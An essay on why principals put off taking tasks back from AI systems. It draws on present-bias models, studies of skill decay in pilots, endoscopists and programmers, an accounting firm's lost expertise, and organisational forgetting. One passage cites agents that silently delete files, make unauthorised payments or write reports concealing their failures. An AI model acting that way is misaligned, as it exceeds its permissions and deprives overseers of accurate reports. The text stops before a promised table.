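# Putting off taking tasks back from AI while the cost of doing so rises

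## Reclaiming a task as a job that can be put off

Reclaiming a task means taking it back from an AI system, so that people again do it, or could do it, without the system. This takes effort and money and reduces output. The reclaiming cost tends to rise with time because people forget what they no longer practise, colleagues who knew the job leave, and the routines around it disappear. A principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the system works, can agree that a task should be taken back and that doing so will be harder next year, and still put it off until then. Economists studied this kind of postponement long before current AI, using examples such as writing a report or saving money. Their models help distinguish a principal who reclaims a task late from one who never does.

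An accounting firm in Northern Europe shows what a principal can lose in the meantime. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the firm's story from 25 interviews, under the pseudonym AccComp. Part of the firm's work was keeping records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Companies write down the value of these assets over the years, using one set of rules for their accounts and another for their taxes. In 2008 AccComp installed a specialised program that calculated the write-downs and produced a finished tax report. The managers wanted to keep the knowledge in the firm, so they made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others. But they only encouraged the others to take outside training, and nobody assessed their skills. One accountant remembered tuning out during the internal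 sessions because the rules were already "thought out behind the software".

In 2015 senior managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that had no fixed-asset functions, and the accountant who had the knowledge left soon after. Some months later the tax agency and several clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. No one had allocated certain depreciation differences, a step the old program had performed automatically and the accountants no longer knew existed. AccComp called in consultants from the program's vendor to trace the errors. Its staff relearned the work from manuals, tax law and old client files, and their skills were clearly recovering by mid-2017.

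The program was specialised accounting software, not AI of the current kind, although Athow (2025), writing for the technology site TechRadar Pro, has since applied the case to the present AI boom. A bigger problem is that people who see no danger are not putting anything off, and the accountants told their interviewers that they had not been worried at all. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call their state complacency. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults perceive dependence on AI, gives a better example of knowing delay. One participant described turning to chatbots "too quickly" while knowing that doing the work would probably be good for them. This is a single remark and doesn't show how common the pattern is, but it does match the principal in the economic models. The equivalent at AccComp would be managers who see the problem and intend to fix it, but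 only after closing this month's accounts.

### Doing, being able to do, and being able to overrule

"Reclaiming" a task can mean that people do it again. AccComp's accountants did this after 2015, when they went back to managing depreciation in spreadsheets, and the firm gave up the time the program had saved. "Reclaiming" can also mean that people are able to do the task while the AI keeps doing it. The principal then keeps the AI's speed but pays for training and practice. AccComp had a reserve of this kind in its one expert, and lost it when that expert resigned.

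A principal may also want to be able to check the AI's work and overrule it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what human oversight includes under the EU's AI Act: watching for anomalies, staying alert to one's own over-reliance, interpreting outputs, and being able to intervene in, reverse, override or disregard what the system does.

AccComp's experience suggests that people need to stay in practice at a task to check an AI's work on it, which makes checking more demanding than it looks. Its accountants remained legally responsible for the tax reports, yet they sent them off without examining them, and when the tax agency had questions, one accountant pasted in the reply that the program suggested. They were entitled to overrule the program but lacked the knowledge to do so. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues divide attentive work into awareness of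 the steps, upkeep of one's knowledge and assessment of the result, and at AccComp all three lapsed during the same years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch the errors of AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little human direction, and that stepping in requires solid knowledge of the task. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, likewise observe that the expertise AI use may wear away is also what people need to supervise AI well.

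The power to overrule an AI depends in part on the ability to do the task without it, to a degree that varies by task. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve, and some professional work is just as easy to check. Fixed-asset accounting was harder to check because the worst error was a missing step, which only someone who knew the whole procedure would notice. Overruling also requires a fallback, because a firm that can reject the AI's tax report but cannot prepare another one still has to file something by the due date.

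Whether to delay is a question only if a task is worth taking back, and a principal may sensibly decide that it isn't. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, say that people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation are not less empowered by the change. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. By that standard, a company that cannot calculate its own depreciation but can easily replace whoever calculates it is still in control of its accounts.

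### The benefit as insurance

On an ordinary day a principal gains little from having reclaimed a task, particularly if people are merely able to do it while the AI carries on. The benefit resembles that of an insurance policy. In its simplest form:

expected benefit per period = p × L

Here p is the chance, in a given period, that the AI fails, becomes unavailable or acts against the principal. L is the loss the principal avoids in that event by being able to take over or overrule the AI. As an invented example, suppose p is 1% a month and L is €300,000 for a firm, which makes the reserve worth €3,000 a month. If the reserve costs €60,000 to build, it pays for itself in 20 months, leaving aside upkeep. Each month of delay loses €3,000 of expected savings, and also raises the €60,000 cost if skills are fading.

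L is only the part of the damage that readiness would prevent, so it depends on which of the three abilities the principal has kept. If a system stops working altogether, the principal needs to be able to do the task, but if it keeps working and does harm, the principal needs to be able to notice. Mitchell and colleagues collect examples of agents that may silently edit or delete files, make unauthorised payments or expose private data, and of agents whose reports conceal their failures. A staff that could do the accounts by hand but never looks at the AI's version has very little protection against harm of that sort.

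The chance p is hard to judge from experience. AccComp's program ran for seven years and, according to the accountants, did its job impeccably until the firm's own managers switched it off. The accountants could not have judged that risk from the program's reliable output, nor could they have judged the risk of a vendor's bankruptcy or a change in the law that way. Reclaiming a task also has a benefit even without a failure, because a firm that cannot do the work itself bargains with its supplier from a weak position, as Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out.

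The principal has to put in time and effort as soon as they start relearning the task, but the benefit, whatever its size, comes later and is mostly harm that does not happen.

### Present bias

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) call such jobs activities with immediate costs. They suppose that virtually everyone choosing in February between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April would choose the seven hours. Given the same choice on the morning of 1 April, most would put the work off, although the only change is that both dates are nearer.

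Ordinary impatience cannot produce this reversal. If people discount the future by the same proportion for each period of delay, their ranking of two dates stays the same whenever anyone asks. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore use a formula with an extra term, which the economists Phelps and Pollak had proposed in 1968:

U(t) = δ^t · u(t) + β · [δ^(t+1) · u(t+1) + … + δ^T · u(T)]

U(t) is the value a person in period t places on the whole course of events from then on. The terms u(t), u(t+1) and so on are the person's wellbeing in each period, up to a last period T, with unpleasant work counted as negative. The ordinary discount factor δ (delta) lies between 0 and 1 and applies once more for each further period, so δ = 1 means no ordinary impatience. The weight β (beta) applies only once to each later period, however far off it is. If β = 1, the formula reduces to ordinary discounting. If β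 is below 1, the person has a present bias, which means they give extra weight to the present over all later periods.

In the April example, with δ = 1, a person choosing in February compares β × 7 with β × 8, because both dates lie in the future, and prefers seven hours for any β. On 1 April the person compares 7 with β × 8, and delays whenever β is below 7/8.

What a person does then depends on how they expect to behave later. A time-consistent principal has β = 1 and carries out earlier plans unless circumstances change. A naive principal has β below 1 but believes the bias will be gone from the next period on. A sophisticated principal has the same β and knows the bias will persist. These two dislike today's work equally and differ only in their forecasts. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that real people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. Some pay for arrangements that restrict their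 later choices, such as savings clubs that lock money away until Christmas, which would be pointless for anyone who trusted their future self. Many also keep predicting that they will have the willpower to stop smoking tomorrow. A partially naive person expects some future bias but too little of it.

### Four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin show the difference with a small example. Someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the cost of writing the report rises from 3 to 5, then 8, then 13. The reward arrives later and is the same whichever Saturday the person chooses, so it doesn't affect the choice. They set δ = 1 and give the two biased types β = 1/2, so those types give a cost on any later Saturday half the weight of the same cost today.

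The time-consistent person has no bias, so they compare costs of 3, 5, 8 and 13 and write the report on the first Saturday, when the cost is lowest. The other two compare the full cost of writing it today with half the cost on the Saturday when they expect to write it if they wait.

| Saturday | Cost that day | Naif's comparison | Naif | Sophisticate's comparison | Sophisticate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
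| 1 | 3 | 3 now, or 5 × ½ = 2.5 on Saturday 2 | waits | 3 now, or 5 × ½ = 2.5 on Saturday 2 | waits |
| 2 | 5 | 5 now, or 8 × ½ = 4 on Saturday 3 | waits | 5 now, or 13 × ½ = 6.5 on Saturday 4 | writes the report |
| 3 | 8 | 8 now, or 13 × ½ = 6.5 on Saturday 4 | waits | 8 now, or 13 × ½ = 6.5 on Saturday 4 | would wait |
| 4 | 13 | no choice left | writes the report | no choice left | would have to write it |

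On the first Saturday, the naif sincerely plans to write the report a week later. The plan is reasonable given that the naif expects to be free of the bias by then and to see that 5 is the lowest cost remaining. But the bias is still there on the second Saturday, and the naif uses the same reasoning to put the report off until the third.

The sophisticate reasons backwards from the fourth Saturday. On the third, an immediate cost of 8 will look worse than 6.5, which is the fourth Saturday's cost of 13 at half weight, so a report still unwritten by then will wait until the fourth. On the second Saturday, the sophisticate therefore compares a cost of 5 now with a discounted cost of 6.5 later, and writes the report. Knowing this in advance, the sophisticate can safely take the first Saturday off. The naif has the same β and faces the same cost of 5 on the second Saturday, but delays, wrongly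 expecting to write the report on the third at a discounted cost of 4.

O'Donoghue and Rabin measure the harm from a long-run view, that of a person before the first Saturday who weights all four equally. By that measure the sophisticate loses 2 compared with the best plan and the naif loses 10. With these costs, the naif waits until the fourth Saturday at any β below 0.6, not just at one half, and writes the report on the first if β is 0.6 or more, so a slight difference in bias can raise the cost from 3 to 13.

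Fading knowledge raises the cost of reclaiming a task, just as the improving films raise the cost of writing the report. One important difference is that the report must be written by the fourth Saturday, so the naif's loss stops growing at 13, whereas reclaiming a task usually has no deadline. AccComp's accountants had no date by which to relearn fixed-asset accounting, and when their managers removed the program, they needed the knowledge immediately. Without a deadline, the sophisticate has no fixed point from which to reason backwards, and the naif may keep planning to start next week forever, as a model without a deadline shows. The reward also now affects the choice, because a principal who never has to do the job may never collect it. The principal therefore has to weigh the insurance value, p × L, against the cost.

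### Why the question arises for AI

Dependence on an AI can be harmful even if the AI does what its principal wants, because what a present-biased principal wants changes with the date. Each week, a naive principal wants the AI to handle the accounts just this once, but also wants to regain the skill in the long run. An AI that grants every weekly request helps produce the whole series of delays, even though the AI is working properly and the principal means each request.

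Current training methods favour the weekly request. Developers tune models partly on people's ratings of single answers, and Denton and colleagues call the resulting neglect of what happens to users over months and years "alignment myopia". *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) goes further and classes the loss of cognitive skills as a form of misalignment. There is some evidence that users' ratings can conflict with their long-run interests. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that a user might end up with distorted beliefs, or with judgements or actions that were not truly their own. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe signs received a higher share of approving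 ratings than the baseline. This finding bears only indirectly on skills, which the researchers did not measure, and they acknowledge that it may reflect a lasting human wish to defer rather than a conflict between present and later interests.

Developers can aim at something better than the rating. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection" and treats the case differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities. This standard comes close to the long-run view in the four-Saturday example. It helps less with a naive principal, who endorses one more week of reliance even on reflection because they fully intend to relearn the task the week after. The document also tells the model to respect people's decisions about their own affairs, so the model may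 voice a doubt, but the principal decides whether to wait. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough to keep people in charge of their societies.

Dependence on AI can also develop without present bias. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model a learner who hands a share of tasks to an AI, raises that share whenever the AI's results are better than their own, and loses skill on whatever they hand over. The model has two stable endpoints, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation, and the learner's starting position determines which one they reach. With the default settings, the AI's skill is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect performance. A learner who starts at that same level and initially delegates more than a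 third of the work ends up with zero skill. A better AI makes this outcome more likely because it outperforms the learner for longer. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show qualitative patterns, not to give a calibrated account of human behaviour, but it does show that a firm's growing dependence is not by itself evidence of procrastination. Their learner responds to results and never plans to take the work back, whereas the naive principal repeatedly plans to do so and expects each time to follow through.

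## How people lose skills they have handed to machines

Huang and Vishnoi assume a loss of skill in their model, and the four-Saturday example also assumes a rising cost. Psychologists have been testing whether people lose skills they stop using for more than a century, most often in studies of pilots, soldiers and medical staff.

Almost all of these researchers tested how well people performed a task they had stopped doing or rarely did. The argument about delay depends instead on how much time and effort people need to take the task back. An accountant who fails a test on depreciation after three years without practice may need a few days to become fluent again, or six months, and the test score alone doesn't show which.

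### Operators who only watch

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator of an industrial plant can move a process to a new level by hand with few adjustments, and it settles smoothly. A beginner overcorrects, and the process swings back and forth around the target. After years of watching automatic controls, an experienced operator may work like a beginner when they take over, and may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. They will also usually be taking over because something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest.

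Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge compares this to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. Even people who have kept up their skills need time to learn what a process is doing before they take over. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who has to step in during an emergency gets no such time.

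Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems may need the largest spending on training, because operators get less practice as a system becomes more reliable. In the insurance formula, a more reliable AI lowers p, the chance that the principal will need the skill, and so gives the principal less reason to take the task back, but it also raises the cost of doing so. Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and knowledge of particular plants, and did not quantify the loss of skill.

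### Pilots flying by hand

Some of the best data comes from pilots, because airlines already test them in simulators that record every movement of the controls. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, then retested them after four months without flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) recounts that these pilots could still scan the instruments and move the controls surprisingly well. Their cognitive skills, including recalling the steps of a procedure, doing mental calculations and picturing where the aircraft was, had deteriorated significantly.

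Airline pilots keep flying but stop doing parts of the job themselves. Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, into a NASA simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off. Only two also turned off the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer, and none ever practised navigating without the flight computer.

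Their hand flying was mostly sound. During the arrival, pilots who steered from the basic instruments missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots on 7 of 48 occasions, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, and how they flew the aircraft had no statistically significant effect. They navigated much worse. Without the flight computer, 15 of the 16 could still tune in a radio beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, three went below the minimum height, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. The pilots who made these mistakes had failed to keep checking the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

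The researchers also falsified some of the instruments and disabled the warnings that would normally flag the fault. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 still followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Those who said they practised such failures in their regular training did no better than the rest. This is discouraging for a principal who wants to be able to overrule an AI, because noticing the problem did not stop most of the pilots from acting on the wrong reading.

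Casner and colleagues interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), and the researchers suggest that following along while the computer navigates may preserve the skill. That is plausible, but the study had 16 pilots and had not tested them earlier, so it is also possible that weak navigators are more likely to let their minds wander.

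In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) looked more closely at hand control. The 66 participants flew Boeing 737s for a British low-fare airline and had just completed their annual licence check. In the simulator, they flew an approach and then abandoned it, with one engine dead and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. An examiner judged that 78% met the airline's desired standard and that the other 22% were weaker but tolerable.

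Total flying hours had no significant relation to any measure of how well the pilots flew, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their airspeed more steadily. The pilots had flown between zero and ten such approaches, with an average of three. After allowing for total hours, the correlation between recent practice and variation in airspeed was −0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the differences between pilots. Ebbatson used about seventy measures of performance, so a few of the 12 significant correlations with recent practice may well be due to chance. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may also choose to do it more often.

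77% of Ebbatson's pilots said that flying highly automated aircraft had worsened their skills. Like the naive principal, and unlike AccComp's accountants, they noticed the loss as it was happening. They may still have underestimated it, since pilots in a 2008 simulator study by Gillen rated their skills above the level they then showed.

Long-haul pilots spend many hours in the air but make few landings, so studying them can help show whether flying skills fade without practice. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at a large European airline. The airline scheduled almost all of them for the test, so they were not volunteers who were keen on flying by hand. Seven captains and two first officers strayed outside the limits that licensing rules set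 for an approach. On a standard measure of average error, the captains were more than twice as far off the ideal path as the first officers. But the captains were also 20 years older on average and had left flight school 25 years before the study, compared with less than five years for the first officers, so age could explain some of the gap.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, dealt with this by adding long-haul first officers and short-haul captains, for a total of 126 pilots. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give the make-up of the four groups:

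| Group | Pilots | Average age | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Haslbeck and Hoermann found that a pilot's fleet was the strongest predictor of precision, and that recent practice counted for more than years since flight school or total hours. Short-haul captains were older than long-haul first officers and had trained longer ago, but they landed about seven times as often. They would have flown worse if age or time since training had been the main cause of imprecise flying. The two fleets also flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and the much heavier A340. Airbus designed them to handle alike, but the difference in aircraft may still explain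 part of the result.

These results seem to conflict with those of Casner and colleagues, who found hand control largely intact, but much of the difference probably comes from how each team measured errors. Casner's team counted an error only when a pilot was more than 10 knots or 300 feet out, or when the needle that shows distance from the correct path had reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far each pilot strayed from the ideal path, including errors far too small for Casner's team to count. A pilot who flies less precisely than before but still lands safely would do well on Casner's measure and badly on theirs. Casner and colleagues also had no well-practised group to compare their pilots with, and they did notice some rustiness. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested only a short approach along a radio beam, so their results cannot show whether the ability to keep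 track of a whole flight fades sooner than hand control.

Most of what people now hand to AI is more like navigating than steering. Preparing a tax report or a piece of software means knowing which steps are complete, what comes next and whether a result makes sense, and AccComp's accountants failed at this when they missed a step. If the pattern Casner found in pilots carries over, the skills that fade badly are also the ones a principal would need to check an AI.

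All these researchers measured how well pilots performed on the day of the test. None retrained the weaker pilots and timed their recovery, so the results show that people get worse at a task they stop practicing, but not how much time or effort they would need to regain the skill.

### How fast skills fade

Armed forces have long been interested in how quickly people forget skills. The American research organisation MITRE notes in *The Doing* (2021) that soldiers must stay prepared for some tasks they may never perform for real in their careers. In 1998, Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) summarises their findings. People tested within a day of training had lost almost nothing. People tested after a year or more scored 1.4 standard deviations lower, so their average score was below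 about nine in ten of the group's scores at the end of training. But half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2% came from gaps of over a year.

*Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin*, combines 1,344 results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13. In Tatel's dissertation, which also draws on 457 sources, they lost the whole gain after about 15 months for accuracy and 27 for speed. Taken at face value, these figures mean that someone who returns to a task after a year has lost nearly half of the speed they gained in training and most of the accuracy. However, the comparison between speed and accuracy is loose because researchers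 tended to measure them on different kinds of task.

Both reviews cover skills with a physical component, such as resuscitation, surgery or typing, and leave out purely mental tasks, so they are only a rough guide to accounting or legal drafting. Arthur and colleagues found that people lost cognitive skills faster than physical ones, which matches the results from the pilots in Casner's simulator. But Tatel found that people kept complex tasks better than simple ones, and real tasks better than artificial laboratory ones, perhaps because they put more effort into learning them. A principal can't clearly predict from these two findings how quickly a claims department will forget its work.

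The loss may not grow steadily with time. Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, combined 111 results on workplace-relevant skills and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. The average was close to zero for gaps in practice of less than a day and ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 for longer gaps, but it had no clear straight-line relation to the length of the gap. Tatel points out that none of these results came from a gap of more than 180 days. There is therefore good evidence that skills fade within a year or so, but little evidence about what happens over a further year.

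Tatel thinks that even the new estimates may be too low. In 378 of the dissertation's 1,352 results, people did better after the gap than before it. Most of these came from gaps of a week or less, when people may still have been improving, but 122 came from longer ones. Some people probably had a chance to practise during the gap. Others may have given up speed for accuracy, or the reverse, and the researchers scored only the one that improved. Another explanation is that people relearn during the test. If a golfer misses the first putt badly and sinks the next nine, the average over ten putts hides most of the forgetting. Tatel treats this relearning as a problem for measuring forgetting, but it is useful for estimating the reclaiming cost because it suggests that part of the lost skill comes back within minutes.

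### Why relearning is usually cheaper than learning

The earliest researchers in this field measured how much practice it took to regain a skill, using themselves as subjects. Tatel describes how Swift learned to type over 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, and then retrained for 11 days. Swift also taught two people to juggle and tested one of them again six years later. Hill learned to type over five months of daily practice and tested how quickly the skill returned after 25 years, and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. These people generally could not match their old performance at first, but they needed much less practice to regain it than to reach it originally.

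Psychologists call this effect savings and express it as a share of the original effort:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

If 11 days of practice fully restored Swift's typing skill after two years without touching a typewriter, he needed 39 fewer days than the 50 he 
first took to learn it, a savings of 78%. A performance test on the first morning would have made his loss look far more serious.

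Savings put a ceiling on one part of the reclaiming cost. If F is the cost of learning a task for the first time and s is the share saved, then:

cost of relearning = F × (1 − s)

When someone has just stopped doing the task, savings (s) are close to 1 and relearning takes almost no time. As they forget, s falls and relearning takes longer. Once s reaches zero, the person is a beginner again and the relearning time stays at F. If a task takes 50 days to learn, relearning it takes 11 days at savings of 78%, 25 days at 50%, and never more than 50 days, however long the person waits.

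The costs in the four-Saturday example grow by 2, then 3, then 5, so each delay adds more than the last. The cost of relearning a personal skill eventually has to level off as it approaches F. A principal who stopped doing a task last year may therefore lose a good deal of skill by waiting another year, while one who stopped 20 years ago loses hardly any more. Rising cost no longer gives the second principal a reason to hurry, but they still forgo the insurance value, p × L, in every period without the skill.

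The evidence that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, even after a long gap, comes mainly from a handful of people typing or juggling. It may not hold for work with many rules and exceptions. A 1999 study of military tasks by Henik and colleagues, cited by Tatel, found that simple refresher exercises often failed to restore the knowledge needed for jobs such as tank gunnery. Recovery has rarely been observed in an office, but at AccComp it took many months of work on live client files. Nobody recorded how long the accountants had first taken to learn fixed-asset accounting, so we can't calculate how much faster they relearned it, if at all.

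The ceiling also holds only if people can relearn the task under the conditions in which they first learned it. AccComp's staff had to relearn the work without their one expert. When an organisation has lost its teachers and records as well as its skills, taking a task back can be harder than learning it was the first time.

### Doctors and programmers who use AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss from current AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could turn into cancer. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI systems to point out suspicious growths on the screen. It compared examinations that doctors did without the AI after its introduction with examinations from the three months before. The doctors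 found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards when working without it. The comparison covered 1,443 patients and 19 highly experienced doctors.

A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI or go without it, so they had no comparison group of similar doctors who never had the AI during the same months. Anything else that changed at the centres between the two periods, such as the workload or the mix of patients, could have contributed.

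Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the ability to recognise a growth but, having grown used to a prompt, lost some of the habit of searching for one. The difference matters to a principal because a habit might return after a few days of working without the AI, whereas a worn-down ability would take retraining. Budzyń and colleagues measured the doctors' performance but did not follow them to see whether, or how quickly, their detection rate recovered, so the study gives a reason to worry about skill but no estimate of how hard it would be to take the task back.

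In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment on people who did not yet have the skill. They asked 52 programmers, most of them in junior positions, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, half with an AI assistant and half without. On a quiz taken afterwards without help, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI had not made its users significantly faster. Programmers who asked it to explain things tended to score higher than those who had it write the code, but this comparison is weaker than the randomised one because people chose how to use the assistant.

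Because the assistant was assigned at random, the experiment supports a causal claim better than the Polish study does. However, it covered a single session and measured knowledge shortly afterward. Shen and Tamkin did not test how much extra time the AI group would have needed to catch up, which would have been the closest measure of the effort of taking a task back. These programmers had also failed to learn something new rather than lost a skill they already had.

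Bainbridge foresaw this problem in 1983. Former manual operators were then supervising automated plants and "riding on their skills", as Bainbridge put it, but later generations would not have those skills. Bainbridge argued that classroom teaching would not fill the gap, because people understand and remember this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. The AccComp accountant who tuned out during training sessions illustrates the difficulty. Casner and colleagues report a more reassuring result, that pilots who once mastered hand-flying retain the skill despite disuse, but they similarly warn that this may no longer hold if flight schools cut back on basic training.

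An expert whose skill has lapsed relearns a task faster than they first learned it, an effect called savings. Someone who has only ever done the task with AI has to learn it from scratch, however soon the team takes it back. Waiting doesn't make that person any worse at the task, but it does make the team worse as a whole, because each year some of the people who once knew the work leave and are replaced by people who never did.

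In a hypothetical team of ten, a lapsed expert needs 10 days to get back to standard and a newcomer needs 50. Taking the task back requires 100 working days if all ten are lapsed experts, 300 once newcomers have replaced five of them, and 500 once newcomers have replaced them all. The example assumes that the experts forget nothing more while they wait, so the whole increase comes from replacing them. The team's total relearning time can therefore keep rising long after each expert's own has levelled off, at a pace that depends on staff turnover.

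## How organisations lose knowledge and what recovery has cost

Unlike the ten people in that example, who can lose only what they know, an organisation that hands a task to an AI can also lose the staff who could train others, its records and tools, its suppliers, and the routines by which people knew when to step in and whom to ask. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) asks how a country could give up nuclear weapons so thoroughly that it would struggle to go back. Ritchie treats a weapons programme as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as that system breaks down and unwritten knowledge fades. Supporters of disarmament want going back to be as hard as possible, while a principal who may need a task back wants to keep it easy, but both need to know what the ability depends on.

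Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how accountants at AccComp regularly dealt with the tax authorities about errors and unclear entries before the company bought its fixed-asset program. The program's reports had so few of these problems that this contact almost stopped, and the accountants then got little practice in explaining their own figures.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in the 1960s that we can know more than we can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Such know-how is called tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People can write down explicit knowledge and copy it,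 but they mostly learn tacit knowledge by working alongside someone who has it. An organisation therefore keeps tacit knowledge only while such a person is around.

In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the difficulty in building an atomic bomb to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. In their 1995 study of nuclear weapons design, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent part of the weapon even if it had the documents.

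A manager judging whether staff could take a task back can make the same mistake as Wigner, because the written part of a job is the easiest to see. The law on fixed assets in AccComp's country was public, but neither it nor the tax agency's rules gave much practical guidance on which depreciation figures belonged on the tax forms. Accountants learned this by doing the work.

AccComp's staff could not list what they had forgotten. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the same firm, describes how the accountants sent in their wishes while the firm was preparing its new system. They did not ask for it to allocate depreciation differences because they did not know that the old program did this. One accountant recalled that the people planning the system had left out what they called a "luxury feature",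 unaware that it was the allocation function. People who have stopped doing a task are therefore likely to underestimate the cost of taking it back, because they leave out the steps they no longer know about.

### How fast organisations forget

Economists have tried to measure how quickly whole organisations forget, mostly in factories and shipyards that make the same product many times. They start from the learning curve, the regular fall in the hours a producer needs per unit as it gains experience. If experience never faded, it would equal the number of units made so far. To allow for forgetting, researchers let the old stock shrink a little in each period:

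E(t) = λ · E(t−1) + q(t)

E(t) is the stock of experience at time t, counted in units such as ships, and q(t) is the output added since the previous period. The factor λ (lambda) is the share of old experience that survives from one period to the next, so 1 − λ is the rate of forgetting. Researchers choose the λ that best explains the hours each producer needed. It is 1 if ships from two years ago help a yard's productivity as much as ships from last month, and lower if mainly the recent ships help. When a firm hands a whole task to an AI, its people gain no new experience, so q(t) falls to zero and the stock shrinks by the same proportion every month.

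Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) used an equation of this kind to study the American yards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They found that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their experience a month, according to the researcher César Hidalgo, whom the blogger kingcnut quotes in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the US National Archives, which were detailed enough to account for changes in the mix of ships. A yard that switches to a more difficult ship needs more hours, and a researcher who doesn't know about the switch will mistake the extra hours for forgetting. The resulting rates of forgetting were much lower than earlier estimates, and Thompson concluded that the true rate may well be zero. Hidalgo gives Thompson's range as 3% to 6% a month.

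In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) studied Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, which took more labour per plane to build after the company cut production. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience a month, or about 39% in a year.

The table below puts these estimates on one scale and shows what each would mean for a producer that stopped for a year. The last column relies on a further assumption that each doubling of experience cuts the hours per unit by a fifth, a common rule of thumb in manufacturing. By this rule, a producer that loses half its experience needs a quarter more hours per unit.

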